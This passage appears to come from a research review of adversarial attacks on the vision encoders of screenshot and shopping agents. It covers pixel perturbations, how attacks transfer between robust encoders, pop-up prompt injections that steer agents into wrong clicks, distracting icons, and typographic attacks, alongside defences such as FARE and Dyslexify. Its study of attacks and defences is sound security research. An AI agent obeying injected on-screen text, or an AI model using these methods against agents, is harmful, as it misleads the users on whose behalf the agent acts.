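| ImageNet photos | 70.4% | 33.3% | 47% |
| Textures | 43.8% | 17.3% | 39% |
| Car models | 63.8% | 12.7% | 20% |
| Aircraft models | 22.0% | 2.6% | 12% |

The encoder did worst on cars and aircraft, where the classes are similar models that differ in small details. The number of classes can't explain this, since the aircraft and everyday-object datasets each have about 100. Unfamiliar style doesn't seem to be the main problem either, because the encoder kept more of its accuracy on sketches than on ImageNet photos, although it had trained on photos.

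A more likely explanation is that a small change in the embedding can make the encoder mistake one aircraft model for another, but not a piano for a starfish. The encoder also classified aircraft poorly before any attack, so many of its correct answers were probably correct by only a small margin. Shopping often requires similarly close distinctions, such as between two towels or two coffee machines.

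One result suggests that FARE copes badly with unfamiliar images. Without an attack, the original CLIP classified 62.6% of satellite pictures correctly, and FARE only 18.3%. On everyday objects, FARE did slightly better than CLIP. FARE evidently failed to imitate CLIP on the satellite pictures. Screenshots could cause a similar failure, but they might not, because CLIP's embeddings of satellite pictures may be unusually fragile.

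The closest test to reading screenshots in these studies is TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in photos, such as shop signs. With Malik and colleagues' FARE encoder, LLaVA kept 18% of its TextVQA accuracy under the stronger attack at 8/255, compared with 28% on the general questions of VQAv2. Schlarmann and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction at 4/255, with 39% kept on TextVQA and 45% on VQAv2. Reading text seems somewhat easier to disrupt than answering other questions, but the gap is modest, and photos of shop signs are a poor substitute for screenshots of pages such as price lists.

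Researchers could test this explanation by training two robust copies of one encoder, one on photographs and the other on screenshots, and attacking both inside the same agent. If the copy trained on screenshots resisted the attacks better, the training images would be part of the reason altered images get through. Until someone runs this test, the difference between photographs and screenshots is a plausible cause without direct evidence.

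### Weaknesses that robust encoders share

The attacks discussed so far mostly assume that the attacker has access to the model. A company might try to prevent that access by training its own robust encoder and keeping the weights secret. An attacker would then have to prepare images on a public robust encoder, such as the released version of FARE, and hope that they also work on the company's encoder.

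Wang and colleagues tested this by showing the images made against each of their four versions of LLaVA, unchanged, to the other three. In the table, each row is the encoder used to make the images and each column is the encoder that received them. Each cell gives the success rate at 4/255, then at 16/255.

| Images made on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on TeCoA | Tested on Sim-CLIP |
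|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% / 39.6% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.6% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| FARE | 2.2% / 31.0% | 13.8% / 34.6% | 7.0% / 25.0% | 11.6% / 33.4% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% / 28.2% | 6.4% / 34.6% | 13.8% / 35.8% | 6.2% / 34.8% |
| Sim-CLIP | 2.4% / 29.8% | 11.8% / 32.6% | 6.0% / 23.8% | 12.8% / 33.2% |

Images altered using ordinary CLIP almost never worked against a robust encoder, even at 16/255. Images altered using one robust encoder worked against another 6% to 12% of the time at 4/255 and 24% to 35% at 16/255.

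Altered images transfer especially well between FARE and Sim-CLIP. At 4/255, images made on FARE succeeded 11.6% of the time on Sim-CLIP, compared with 12.8% for images made on Sim-CLIP itself, so an attacker who had only FARE would have done almost as well. Images transferred between TeCoA and either of the others were about half as effective as images made on the target encoder itself. A likely reason is that FARE and Sim-CLIP are both trained by comparing embeddings of clean and altered images, whereas TeCoA is trained using class names.

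All four versions of LLaVA share a projector and a language model, but Wang and colleagues point out that images made on CLIP pass through the same parts and still fail to transfer. That is a good argument that the encoders matter. It doesn't show that adversarial training alone produces the shared weakness, because FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP also started from the same CLIP weights and trained on the same photos.

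Their tests on image classifiers help to separate these causes. Among four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, images made on one succeeded on another 5.8% of the time on average at 4/255. Images made on an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, succeeded only 0.4% of the time on a robust ResNet-50 with the same architecture. So robust classifiers with different architectures can share weaknesses, and having the same architecture isn't enough for an attack to transfer. The effect is small, though. Images made on the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 2.8% of the time on three other ordinary classifiers, about half the rate among the robust ones.

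Wang and colleagues also compared which pixels matter to each encoder. For every channel value in a photo, they calculated how the model's loss would change if the value rose, and recorded +1 for a noticeable increase, −1 for a noticeable decrease and 0 for almost no change. They then took the cosine between two encoders' records. For example, the records (1, 0, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 1) have a cosine of about 0.82, while (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) have a cosine of 0.

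Across 100 photos, the robust encoders' sensitivity records resembled one another but had near-zero similarity to ordinary CLIP's. The robust encoders' sensitive pixels were concentrated on the objects in the picture, while CLIP's were scattered. An attack on CLIP therefore puts much of its allowed change into pixels that a robust encoder largely ignores, which would explain why it fails to transfer.

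At a budget of 16/255, images made on the robust encoders also succeeded 28–31% of the time on ordinary CLIP, compared with 1–2% at 4/255. A weakness found only in robust encoders wouldn't cause this. The larger changes may have damaged the picture's content enough to mislead almost any encoder. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about large budgets and treat 4/255 as their main test. Size alone can't be the cause, though, because equally large changes made on CLIP did almost no harm to the robust encoders.

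The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", overstates the risk to these encoders at 4/255, where transfer attacks failed on about nine questions in ten. The attacks also only had to cause a wrong answer, and forcing an agent to click on a particular product would probably be harder. But keeping a robust encoder's weights secret gives less protection than it might seem. Switching at random between FARE and Sim-CLIP would add little, because images that defeat one often defeat the other.

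Images made on ordinary CLIP almost never succeeded, even at 16/255, which confirms that testing a robust encoder requires an attack optimised against it. This also makes it more doubtful that PriceBlind's 58% success rate against FARE came from reused images.

### Does moving the embedding change what the picture shows?

Many attacks try to move a photo's embedding towards a target, as in the example of the blue towel and the red blanket. The attacker can easily check the resulting similarity score, but it comes from the same encoder the attacker optimised against. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested whether an unrelated model would also detect signs of the target in a picture with a high score.

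Researchers attacked six encoders: ordinary CLIP, four adversarially trained versions of it, and SigLIP, an ordinary encoder from a different family. For each photo, the attack increased its similarity to the name of a target class and reduced its similarity to the name of the true class. The researchers then gave the altered photos to a ResNet-50 classifier that had played no part in the attack.

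Their main measure compares the target with other possible answers:

evidence = (rise in the target's score) − (average rise for 16 other classes)

Each score is measured relative to all the other classes. If the target's score rises by 4 and the scores of 16 randomly chosen classes rise by 1 on average, the evidence is 3. The subtraction matters because an attack can raise the scores of many wrong classes at once without making the image look like the target in particular.

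For scale, Yang and Zhou also blended photos with real pictures of the target class. They used the evidence from an equal blend, 5.37, as their reference level. The table shows the results of 300 attacks on each encoder at each budget.

| Attacked encoder | Similarity to target at 16/255 | Evidence at 4/255 | Evidence at 16/255 | Evidence at 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
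| FARE | 0.35 | 0.31 | 2.44 | 3.40 |
| TeCoA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 3.16 | 5.24 |

Photos altered using ordinary CLIP score the highest similarity to the target, as measured by the encoder itself, but the separate classifier finds almost no evidence of the target in them. It finds much more in photos altered using the robust encoders at 16/255 and above, even though their similarity scores are lower. At 64/255, a budget large enough for the changes to be plainly visible in many pictures, the target was among the classifier's five most likely answers for 29.3% of the images made on TeCoA, 19.0% of those made on FARE and 1.3% of those made on CLIP.

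None of the encoders reached the reference level. TeCoA came closest, at 5.24. When Yang and Zhou measured the reference again on other photos, they got 4.65, which TeCoA would have passed, so they call TeCoA's case undecided. At 4/255, every encoder's evidence was close to zero.

Within a single robust encoder, photos whose embeddings moved further towards the target also tended to give more evidence, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51, but there was no detectable relationship within CLIP. Similarity to the target doesn't work for comparing encoders either, since SigLIP had low similarity and low evidence. Extra optimisation didn't reliably increase the evidence. A longer attack on FARE at 64/255 raised the similarity from 0.38 to 0.54, but the evidence fell slightly, from 3.38 to 2.99.

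These results fit well with those of Wang and colleagues. To move a robust encoder's embedding by much, an attacker may have to add features that other networks also respond to. Such an image would transfer more easily than one that exploits peculiarities of ordinary CLIP. This link between the two studies is an inference. Yang and Zhou also caution that the existing encoders they compared differ in more than their adversarial training, and they couldn't confirm the perturbation budget used to train their copy of FARE.

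An altered image can still be harmful when a separate classifier finds no sign of the change. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues could make LLaVA with ordinary CLIP produce any of six chosen sentences, although Yang and Zhou's attack of the same size left almost no sign of its target in their CLIP images. The attacks differed, but the altered towel only has to pass for a red blanket to the agent's own encoder and language model.

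For the same reason, a lower similarity score is weak evidence that a defence works. At 4/255, FARE cut the score the attack reached from 0.43 to 0.24, but the separate classifier found almost nothing in either set of images. Yang and Zhou did not connect their encoders to a language model, so their experiment can't show how often an agent would have clicked on the wrong product.

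## Do robust encoders help against misleading text and pop-ups that people can read?

Robust encoders probably give little protection against readable injections. They are trained only on small pixel changes, and a false label or a pop-up is a very large one. An accurate encoder should also pass such text on, since it is on the screen, and the mistake comes later, when the agent trusts it. This is an inference, because the published tests of TeCoA and FARE use small pixel changes, and no known test of either uses readable injections. Qian and Kang could have run one, but they tested their robust encoders only against PriceBlind, not against their "Best Deal" banner or pop-up.

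### Why the training doesn't cover readable text

Black lettering on a white button changes pixel values from 255 to 0, about 64 times the 4/255 budget used to train the more robust FARE encoder. Adversarial training searches only images within that budget, so it never produces a picture with new words in it.

A bigger perturbation budget wouldn't fix this. At 128/255, an attacker could turn any image into the same flat grey, because every pixel value from 0 to 255 is within 128 of the middle. An encoder that was stable at that budget would have to give the grey image nearly the same embedding as every photo in the training set, which would make it useless.

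FARE's design also limits its help against misleading text. Suppose a seller puts a card reading "RED BLANKET" beside the blue towel, and ordinary CLIP gives this photo the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The photo is unaltered, so FARE is designed to reproduce CLIP's embedding of it. If the new embedding is within 0.1 of the old one, the inequality that Schlarmann and colleagues proved allows each cosine to change by at most 0.2. The photo's cosine with "a red blanket" was 0.96 and stays above 0.75, while its cosine with "a blue towel" was 0.28 and stays below 0.49. The guarantee that protects the towel from small pixel changes therefore also preserves the effect of the card.

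A robust encoder might happen to read small text less well than the original encoder. This would weaken some injections, but the encoder would also read prices less well.

### Pop-ups that tell the agent to click

The best-known test of readable injections on screenshot agents, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It added pop-ups to 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena. Each pop-up contained a phrase echoing the user's request, an instruction to click and a fake "OK" button. Agents built on five commercial models clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. For agents that received only the screenshot, the rate ranged from 80% with Gemini 1.5 to 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

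Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The variations on the basic attack are more useful, and the table shows them for a screenshot agent built on GPT-4-Turbo.

| Version of the test | Steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up |
|---|---|
| Standard pop-up | 93.3% |
| Pop-up at half the size | 87.4% |
| Blank pop-up | 2.4% |
| "ADVERTISEMENT" in place of "OK" | 66.5% |
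| General warning to ignore pop-ups | 95.9% |
| Warning that also covers instructions to click | 52.0% |

The agent almost never clicked a blank pop-up, even though it changes the screenshot's pixels about as much as a pop-up with text. The attack therefore worked almost entirely because of the text, which even a perfectly stable encoder would pass to the language model.

The general warning had no useful effect. The specific one nearly halved the rate for this agent, but it helped much less when the agent also received numbered boxes and a text list of elements. The rate then fell from 91.8% to 72.3% on OSWorld and from 62.1% to 60.2% on VisualWebArena. Zhang and colleagues also point out that such a warning could make an agent ignore legitimate instructions on a page. Repeating a warning at every step reduced the clicks further, but the rate rose again when the researchers slightly reworded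 the pop-up.

The standard attack assumes that the attacker knows what the user asked for, which an advertiser normally wouldn't. When another model guessed the request from the screen, the attack's success rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9%.

In one successful attack on a flight-booking page, the agent's written reasoning correctly named the departure field as the next thing to click, but the agent then gave the pop-up's coordinates. Text on a screen can evidently steer a click without leaving any trace in the agent's reasoning, so it may be too simple to say that the agent "trusts" the pop-up.

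### Harmless-looking icons

Developers can train agents to be suspicious of commands in pop-ups, but an added icon contains no command. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added ordinary interface icons to 885 screenshots from phones, computers and websites, each paired with an instruction and one correct element to click. A vision-language model proposed which icons to add and where, and software pasted in the nearest match from a large collection of real icons, without covering the correct element or closely duplicating it. They repeated this for up to five rounds of three attempts each, keeping the most promising icons from each round on the screen.

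The researchers tested 19 models. In their main comparison of nine, the models eventually missed the correct element on anywhere from about 22% of screenshots (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to almost 90% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B). The highest figure deserves little weight, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked correctly on only 11% of the unaltered screenshots, and random icons also made it miss about 82% of those. The table shows results for three other models when the icons were chosen against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open-weight model trained to operate computers.

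| Model | Missed with random icons | Missed after one round | Missed after five rounds | Clicked an added icon within five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | about 23% | 23.9% | 51.7% | 23.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | about 8% | 13.0% | 33.0% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 3% | 7.0% | 22.2% | 15.3% |

The last column is the closest to an attack success rate, but it counts a screenshot as a success if any of up to 15 attempts worked. It therefore doesn't measure how likely one altered page is to fool an agent. The search also used the user's instruction and the location of the correct element, which a merchant wouldn't have, and every test ended with a single click on a still image.

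Icons chosen against GUI-Owl-7B worked about as well on each model as those chosen against UI-TARS. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models misread interface layouts in similar ways. By contrast, the malicious image patches of Aichberger and colleagues failed completely on a model they had not been prepared for. If an attack works equally well on models from several suppliers, it probably doesn't depend on the fine pixel sensitivities that adversarial training removes. An agent might resist these icons better if it were better at telling similar buttons apart, but that would require improving its ordinary accuracy rather than its adversarial robustness.

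### Written words that override the picture

Some readable injections expose a fault in the encoder itself. In a typographic attack, words in an image override what the image shows. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits the discovery to Goh and colleagues, who found that CLIP would classify an object according to a handwritten label on it. It also reports that the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26% on the benchmark from *SCAM* (2025).

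An ideal encoder would represent both the towel and the card reading "RED BLANKET". CLIP's summary vector can move so far towards the words that the towel no longer determines the match. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP responsible for this shift. They trained simple classifiers to identify the written word from the summary vector after each layer. The classifiers did poorly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer, whereas information about the object built up gradually.

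The words reach the summary vector through attention heads, small components that control how much one vector takes from each of the others. To find the heads that carry text, Hufe and colleagues placed words at a known position in 10,000 photos and calculated, for each head,

T = Σ (attention on the patches with text / attention on all patches)

where the sum runs over the photos and the attention is the summary vector's. If a head gives 0.60 of its attention to patches, and 0.45 of that falls on the text, the photo adds 0.75 to the head's score. Only a few heads scored very high, all of them in the second half of the network.

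### Dyslexify

Dyslexify switches such heads off without retraining the model. It goes through the heads from the highest score down and stops each one from writing to the summary vector if this improves accuracy on images with misleading words. It ends when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a total of one percentage point, or when too many heads in a row bring no improvement. Depending on the model, it switches off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads.

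Hufe and colleagues tested the method on CLIP used as an image classifier. The table shows three of their five models before and after the change. The misleading words were class names printed on photos from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the reading test, CLIP had to pick from a short list the word that appeared in a picture.

| CLIP model | Photos with misleading words | Ordinary photos | Reading test |
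|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

ViT-G had the largest gain, 22.06 percentage points, and lost less than one point on ordinary photos. That result is excellent for a classifier that never needs to read, but a shopping agent has to read prices, product titles and the words on buttons. Scores on the reading test fell by between 8 and 30 points across all five models. Hufe and colleagues advise against using these models for any application that benefits from text recognition.

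Dyslexify might also change little in agents built like LLaVA. It protects only the summary vector, while LLaVA's language model reads the patch vectors, which still carry the text. An agent with a Dyslexify encoder might therefore still read both the price and the false label. Removing text from the patch vectors too would hide the price along with the label.

In the same study, a cruder defence beat Dyslexify on all five models. Software located the text in each image and blurred it, which raised ViT-G's accuracy on the misleading photos to 79.6%. But an agent using a shop page needs to read the text, so it can't blur all of it.

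### Suppressing text only when it appears

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) present a successor designed to avoid interfering with images that contain no text. They broke each head's output down into simpler features and checked which images activated each one. The images that activate a Siamese cat feature look alike, while a feature activated by a shampoo bottle, a street sign and a book cover probably responds to lettering. The average cosine similarity between the images' CLIP embeddings separates the two cases, so the method can find text heads without labelled photos.

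In the adaptive version, software suppresses a text head only if its output is unusually strong for the image at hand:

(r − μ) / σ > θ

Here r is the size of the head's contribution to the summary vector, and θ is a threshold. The mean and standard deviation of r on photos without text are μ and σ. With μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and θ = 1, a contribution of 3 would trigger suppression, but one of 2.3 would not.

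On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading words, the five CLIP models averaged 55.1% accuracy undefended, 66.1% with Dyslexify and 70.8% with the better of two new ways of selecting heads. An adaptive version of that method averaged 69.4% on RTA-100 and 81.2% on ordinary photos, compared with 81.5% on ordinary photos for the undefended models. The biggest gain, 46.9 points, was on a much smaller set of photos with sticky notes. The abstract reports a loss of up to 1% on ordinary images, but one always-on version lowered the largest model's accuracy by about three points, which the adaptive version reduced to 0.4.

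The adaptive rule suits photographs much better than screenshots. Nearly every screenshot contains text, so a threshold calibrated on photos without text would probably trigger almost all the time. The selected heads also can't distinguish a false label from a true price, because they seem to respond to how writing looks regardless of what it means. When Liu, Ye and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, their method ranked the heads in almost the same order on the smallest model and in a similar order on a larger one.

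In tests on newer question-answering models, switching off the selected heads slightly improved Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL on questions about pictures with misleading text, and made no real difference to InternVL3.5. Switching off the selected heads instead of randomly chosen ones mattered mainly on the hardest questions. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) claims "substantial gains" for a similar method on the same benchmark, so the size of the benefit is unsettled. Liu, Ye and colleagues did not measure how much reading ability models lose with their method, and they did not test any agents.

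### Reading the text without obeying it

An agent needs to read everything but act only on the text relevant to its task. *QuISE* (2026) attempts something like this for question-answering models. It replaces influential words in the image and checks whether the answer changes, without access to the encoder.

Some evidence suggests that the language model matters more here than the encoder. In *SCAM*, LLaVA and Gemma 3 models with larger language models were harder to mislead with written words. Larger LLaVA models also read text better, even though the ones compared on reading all used the same vision encoder. Good reading and resistance to misleading text can therefore improve together, though *SCAM* also cites a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues in which the models that read better were easier to mislead.

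## How much ordinary accuracy does robustness cost?

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered images, and the drop varies a lot between tasks. In LLaVA, a FARE encoder lowered scores by about a tenth on captioning and general questions about photos, but by more than a quarter on questions that require reading text. Screenshot agents read text constantly, so the larger drop matters more for them. Some newer encoders, adversarially trained on huge collections of web images and captions, lose much less accuracy.

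### Why robustness and accuracy can conflict

An image classifier can become very accurate by adding up many faint patterns, each nearly useless alone. Suppose a classifier has to tell towels from blankets. One feature, such as the overall shape, points to the right answer in 90% of photos, and small pixel changes can't alter it. The photos also contain 10,000 faint texture patterns. Each pattern's strength varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, but averages 0.03 in photos of towels and −0.03 in photos of blankets.

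A single pattern gives the right answer only 51% of the time. The sum of all 10,000 patterns has a mean of 300 for towels and −300 for blankets, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on that sum.

An attacker who can shift every pattern by 0.06 can move the average for a towel from 0.03 to −0.03. The sum then averages −300, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the clear feature is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack, so its clean accuracy is about ten points lower than the first classifier's.

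A better classifier couldn't avoid this loss of accuracy. A towel photo with reversed patterns looks just like a clean photo of a blanket with a towel's shape. If the classifier calls such photos towels, it gets the attacked towels right and those clean blankets wrong. More training data wouldn't help, because nothing in the photos separates the two cases.

Real photos have many clear features, and an attacker can't reverse every faint one, so the example shows only that a conflict is possible. Measuring how large the conflict is in practice requires experiments.

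### What happens to fine detail

Adversarial training discourages an encoder from relying on features that small pixel changes can alter, even useful ones. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this changes the early layers of CLIP. The first layer of a FARE encoder had become more sensitive to broad shapes and less sensitive to fine patterns, so it acts like a slight blur.

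The robust encoder's next component, the first attention block, had almost stopped responding to the picture. Nie and colleagues compared the block's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 in the robust encoder and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. Later blocks in the robust encoder appear to process the edges and textures that CLIP processes in its first block.

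A slight blur removes some of an attacker's changes, but it can also remove the thin strokes of small print. Nie and colleagues did not test whether their robust encoders read text less well, so applying this trade-off to those encoders is an inference.

In principle, text should be easier to protect than faint textures. Black letters differ from a white background by 255 levels, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reduce that difference only to 239. The letters stay legible, so an encoder could be robust and still read them. The argument is weaker for small print, because shrinking a screenshot turns thin dark strokes into pale grey ones. Still, if a robust encoder reads large, high-contrast text badly, the cause is more likely to be its training than an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy.

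### Losses that come from the training data

Most robust encoders are trained on ImageNet photos, and they seem to lose some accuracy by fitting those photos too closely. Nie and colleagues tested this by replacing the parts of ordinary CLIP with the matching parts of a FARE encoder, one after another, starting from the input. On ImageNet, replacing the early layers raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy, as expected if there is a tradeoff between the two. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower images, replacing the later layers lowered both. A tradeoff alone would have raised one while lowering the other, so the later layers had probably adapted to ImageNet in ways that don't suit flowers.

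*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for PMG-AFT, which, like TeCoA, trains on ImageNet's class names but also keeps the model's predictions close to CLIP's. PMG-AFT classified 61.7% of clean ImageNet photos correctly, slightly more than ordinary CLIP's 59.8%. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, its accuracy was 21.5%, compared with CLIP's 33.3%.

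PMG-AFT's gain on ImageNet shows that the accuracy lost on one set of images can be a poor guide to the loss on another, and screenshots differ from ImageNet photos more than most test sets do. The gain doesn't mean that robustness comes without any loss of accuracy, because ordinary CLIP had no special training on ImageNet's classes.

### Clean and attacked scores in LLaVA

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues published the most useful comparison of these accuracy losses in a vision-language model. They put different encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested each version on 500 images per dataset. The table gives the clean score, then the score under their stronger attack at 8/255, which is twice the perturbation limit used to train the FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders. Caption scores are CIDEr, and the other two columns show the share of correct answers.

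| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.3 / 1.6 | 75.5% / 0% | 42.9% / 0% |
| FARE | 108.7 / 17.9 | 67.1% / 19.1% | 31.0% / 5.7% |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 / 15.0 | 65.1% / 21.8% | 24.9% / 4.7% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 77.3 / 11.3 | 57.9% / 13.2% | 9.8% / 1.2% |
| AdvXL-G | 108.4 / 45.3 | 67.5% / 32.4% | 22.6% / 9.4% |
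| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 / 53.1 | 72.4% / 37.6% | 39.0% / 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial instruction tuning | 112.8 / 56.2 | 67.6% / 42.8% | 36.3% / 18.4% |

Developers pretrained the AdvXL encoders adversarially, attacking the images throughout training on web-scale collections of images and captions. AdvXL-G had a further stage of adversarial training on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, did not have this stage.

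AdvXLCLIP-L did better than FARE on every measure in the table. It lost less than 1% of CLIP's caption score and about 4% of its VQAv2 accuracy, while FARE lost 10% and 11%. Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scored two to three times as high as FARE. On TextVQA, it answered 29.5% of questions correctly under a basic attack at 4/255, close to FARE's 31.0% with no attack.

All the robust encoders lost a larger share of CLIP's accuracy on TextVQA than on VQAv2. The loss on TextVQA was 28% for FARE, 42% for Sim-CLIP and 47% for AdvXL-G, but only 9% for AdvXLCLIP-L. A developer who looked only at captions or VQAv2 would rate FARE and AdvXL-G equally good on clean images, although AdvXL-G is much worse at reading text.

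The final training on ImageNet may be much of the reason AdvXL-G reads text poorly. Malik and colleagues describe AdvXLCLIP-H as AdvXL-H without that stage. On clean images, LLaVA answered 21.0% of TextVQA questions correctly with AdvXL-H and 42.3% with AdvXLCLIP-H, almost the same as with ordinary CLIP. Under the stronger attack, the figures were 8.1% and 17.8%. If the ImageNet stage is the only difference between the two encoders, it roughly halved LLaVA's accuracy both on clean images and under attack. This is good evidence that much of the usual loss of accuracy is avoidable, although AdvXLCLIP-H is larger than the CLIP encoder it nearly matches.

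Robust encoders can also make a model report things that aren't in the picture. Malik and colleagues tested this with POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is present, scored from 0 to 100. LLaVA scored 86.4 with ordinary CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L. An agent with the same weakness might try to click a button that isn't on the page, but POPE uses photos and doesn't test this.

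### How far TextVQA stands in for a screenshot

TextVQA is the closest of these tests to reading a screen, but its photos, of subjects such as shop signs, tend to show a few words in fairly large type. An online shop's page may have dozens of prices and titles in small type, and an agent has to match each price with the right product. An encoder that is only just accurate enough to read signs could fail on such a page.

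TextVQA answers are also in words, whereas many screenshot agents have to give coordinates. If an encoder preserved the content of a price label but lost some precision about its position, the agent could read the price correctly but click beside it.

Even with ordinary CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 answers fewer than half of the questions, so the test can't show how much accuracy a current agent with near-perfect reading would lose. The sample is also only 500 questions, which gives a score near 40% a margin of error of roughly four points. The 3.9-point gap between CLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L could therefore be due to chance, though the 12-point gap between CLIP and FARE is much harder to explain that way.

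Qian and Kang's shopping agent lost only one to three points of clean accuracy with a robust encoder. But it had to choose between just two items with very different prices, and the cheaper item would often still look cheaper if the agent misread a digit, so a mild loss of reading ability could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Does imitating CLIP limit robustness?

Malik and colleagues argue that keeping embeddings close to CLIP's, as FARE does, limits how robust an encoder can become. CLIP's embeddings depend partly on fragile patterns, and an encoder that has to reproduce those embeddings can't completely stop relying on the patterns. The large-scale encoders don't have this restriction, but the language model has to learn to use their embeddings.

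Their results fit the argument but don't isolate the cause. Unlike FARE, AdvXLCLIP-L isn't tied to CLIP's embeddings, but it also learned from captions and had a far larger training set. The ViT-B/16 encoder in the table isn't tied to CLIP's embeddings either, and it did worse than FARE on both clean and attacked images. It is a smaller network that learned only from ImageNet, so removing the restriction isn't enough by itself. A fairer test would train two encoders of the same size on the same web images, one with FARE's objective and one without it.

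Malik and colleagues also compared their approach with AdPO, which trains the encoder through a language model's descriptions. AdPO did somewhat better than FARE but was similarly limited under the stronger attack, which they take as further evidence of a ceiling. However, AdPO was also trained on ImageNet, so a lack of varied training data could explain the result equally well.

### The alignment test

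Building a vision-language model around every candidate encoder would be expensive, so Malik and colleagues devised a cheaper test to run first. It measures how easily an encoder's output can be converted into CLIP's embeddings. They leave the robust encoder φ_r unchanged and train only a matrix W, to

minimise the average of 1 − cos(φ_CLIP(x), W · φ_r(x))

over a set of images x. A matrix can reweight and combine the entries of an embedding but can't add information about the image. If the converted embeddings match CLIP's well, the robust encoder must already represent much of the same content.

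They then classify images under attacks at 1/255 by comparing the converted embeddings with the embeddings of class names. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well across many datasets, while encoders trained only on ImageNet did poorly. In LLaVA, the two AdvXL encoders were also more robust than the ViT-B/16 encoder trained on ImageNet.

The alignment test therefore predicted the broad result, but for only three encoders, one of them much smaller than the others. It did not predict the drop in reading accuracy. AdvXL-G did well on the test, but its accuracy on TextVQA was only slightly more than half of CLIP's. Anyone choosing an encoder for a screenshot agent would also need a reading test, which could use the same matrix with pictures of words.

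### Training the language model on attacked images

A developer can gain more robustness by also training the language model on altered images. LLaVA's training normally ends with instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer questions about pictures. The adversarial version first searches for pixel changes that make the correct answer less likely, then adjusts the projector and the language model to make that answer more likely again. Malik and colleagues used a three-step search, limited pixel changes to 4/255, and kept the robust encoder's weights fixed.

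With AdvXLCLIP-L, the training raised average question accuracy under the stronger attack from 25.9% to 30.2%, and the average caption score from 41.6 to 43.5. Clean question accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. The average clean caption score fell from 96.1 by either about four points or about seven, because the paper reports an average of 92.1 after the training but its scores for the two datasets average 88.8.

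The same training badly damaged a LLaVA model with ordinary CLIP. Its clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its clean question accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, while its scores under the stronger attack stayed at about zero. This is probably because the altered images changed CLIP's embeddings so much that the language model couldn't recover the right answer from them, and training on those images then made it rely less on images in general.

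Updating the robust encoder during this stage lowered the caption score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean scores rose slightly. This supports freezing a robust encoder while training the rest of an agent, even when the later training is adversarial.

Getting the gains from large-scale pretraining takes more compute and more work than using FARE, which takes little compute and fits into an existing LLaVA model. AdvXLCLIP-L required adversarial training on web-scale data, and Malik and colleagues then had to train LLaVA's projector and language model to work with it. A company can download the encoder instead of training it, but would still have to train the projector and language model.

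### Cheaper ways to preserve accuracy

Researchers have also looked for ways to preserve more clean accuracy without training on that scale. The table compares three methods with FARE. The scores are average image classification accuracies, and FARE's scores differ between rows because each paper used its own encoders, datasets and attacks.

| Method | Clean accuracy | FARE, clean | Under attack | FARE, under attack | Attack budget |
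|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-AFT, ViT-B/16 | 51.6% | 50.3% | 25.8% | 22.4% | 4/255 |
| QT-AFT, ViT-L/14 | 57.2% | 54.5% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 4/255 |
| AdvFLYP | 55.8% | 59.5% | 37.7% | 21.0% | 1/255 |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 56.2% | 57.2% | 52.8% | 4/255 |

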